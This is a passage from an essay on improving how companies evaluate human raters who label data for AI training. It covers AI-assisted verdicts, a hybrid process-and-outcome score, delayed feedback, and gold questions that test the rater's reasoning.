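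Even quotations stopped making a measurable difference after the pool of workers had gained practice and their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. A company should therefore keep an unassisted group for comparison and repeat the test as its raters improve. Raters should probably also record their own judgment before they see any verdict from an AI.

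### The design of a hybrid evaluation

Companies could also reduce noise by changing how they evaluate raters. The proposals below try to keep the guidance that process accountability gives raters while still checking their results. No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of these proposals makes AI labels more consistent.

| Proposal | Closest evidence | Tested on labellers? |
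|---|---|---|
| Reviewers grade rationales without knowing the results | Peer grading in the forecasting tournament | No |
| Raters get a combined score for process and results | The tournament's hybrid group | No |
| Raters get feedback on results late, over many labels | The arithmetic of chance | No |
| Gold questions ask for a reason as well as an answer | Crowd workers who had to copy a supporting excerpt | Only the request for an excerpt |

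A reviewer who grades a rationale shouldn't know who wrote it or whether the label matched the trusted answer. People tend to think less of a decision when they know it turned out badly, so a reviewer who knew the outcome would end up grading it again instead of the process. The reviewer should check specific points, such as whether the rater noticed a missing dose. General impressions are a poor guide, since the grades given to rationales in experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen were almost unrelated to the writers' accuracy. Two reviewers should grade some of the same rationales so that the company can measure and correct differences in how strictly they grade.

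The process and outcome grades can then form a hybrid score:

$$\text{score} = w\,z_{process} + (1-w)\,z_{outcome}$$

Here $w$ is the stated weight on process, and both grades are converted to z-scores. Without this rescaling, the stated weight can be misleading. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.3 points for process grades and 10 for gold-question scores, a simple average depends almost entirely on the gold-question scores.

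In the tournament, individuals in the hybrid group forecast about as accurately as those in the outcome group, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about consistency. A company could reasonably start by weighting process and outcome equally, then give process more weight where the outcome is noisy. If the outcome is the later score of a trained model, its weight for an individual rater should be close to zero, because that score hardly depends on one rater.

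Less frequent feedback would give raters less reason to react to luck. Suppose a rater has an 80% chance of getting each gold question right. If she gets a score for each batch of 20 gold questions, it will differ from the previous score by at least ten percentage points a little over half the time. With batches of 200, a difference that large will occur less than 2% of the time.

Waiting also means that a rater with a bad method will use it for longer. The company can limit this problem by correcting clear misreadings of the guidelines at once and holding back only the scores. These corrections still address the rater's process, and they don't depend on luck.

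Gold questions would be harder to guess correctly if they also tested raters' reasons. A rater might have to choose the better of two answers and then mark which of five sentences contains the other answer's mistake. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of choosing the better answer but only a 10% chance of getting both parts right.

The marking scheme would have to accept every sound reason, or raters would lose marks for noticing something its writer had missed. A company could have several specialists answer each question independently and keep only the questions for which they gave compatible reasons. Raters could still ask a chatbot for both the answer and the reason, so the company would also need some supervised sessions without chatbots.
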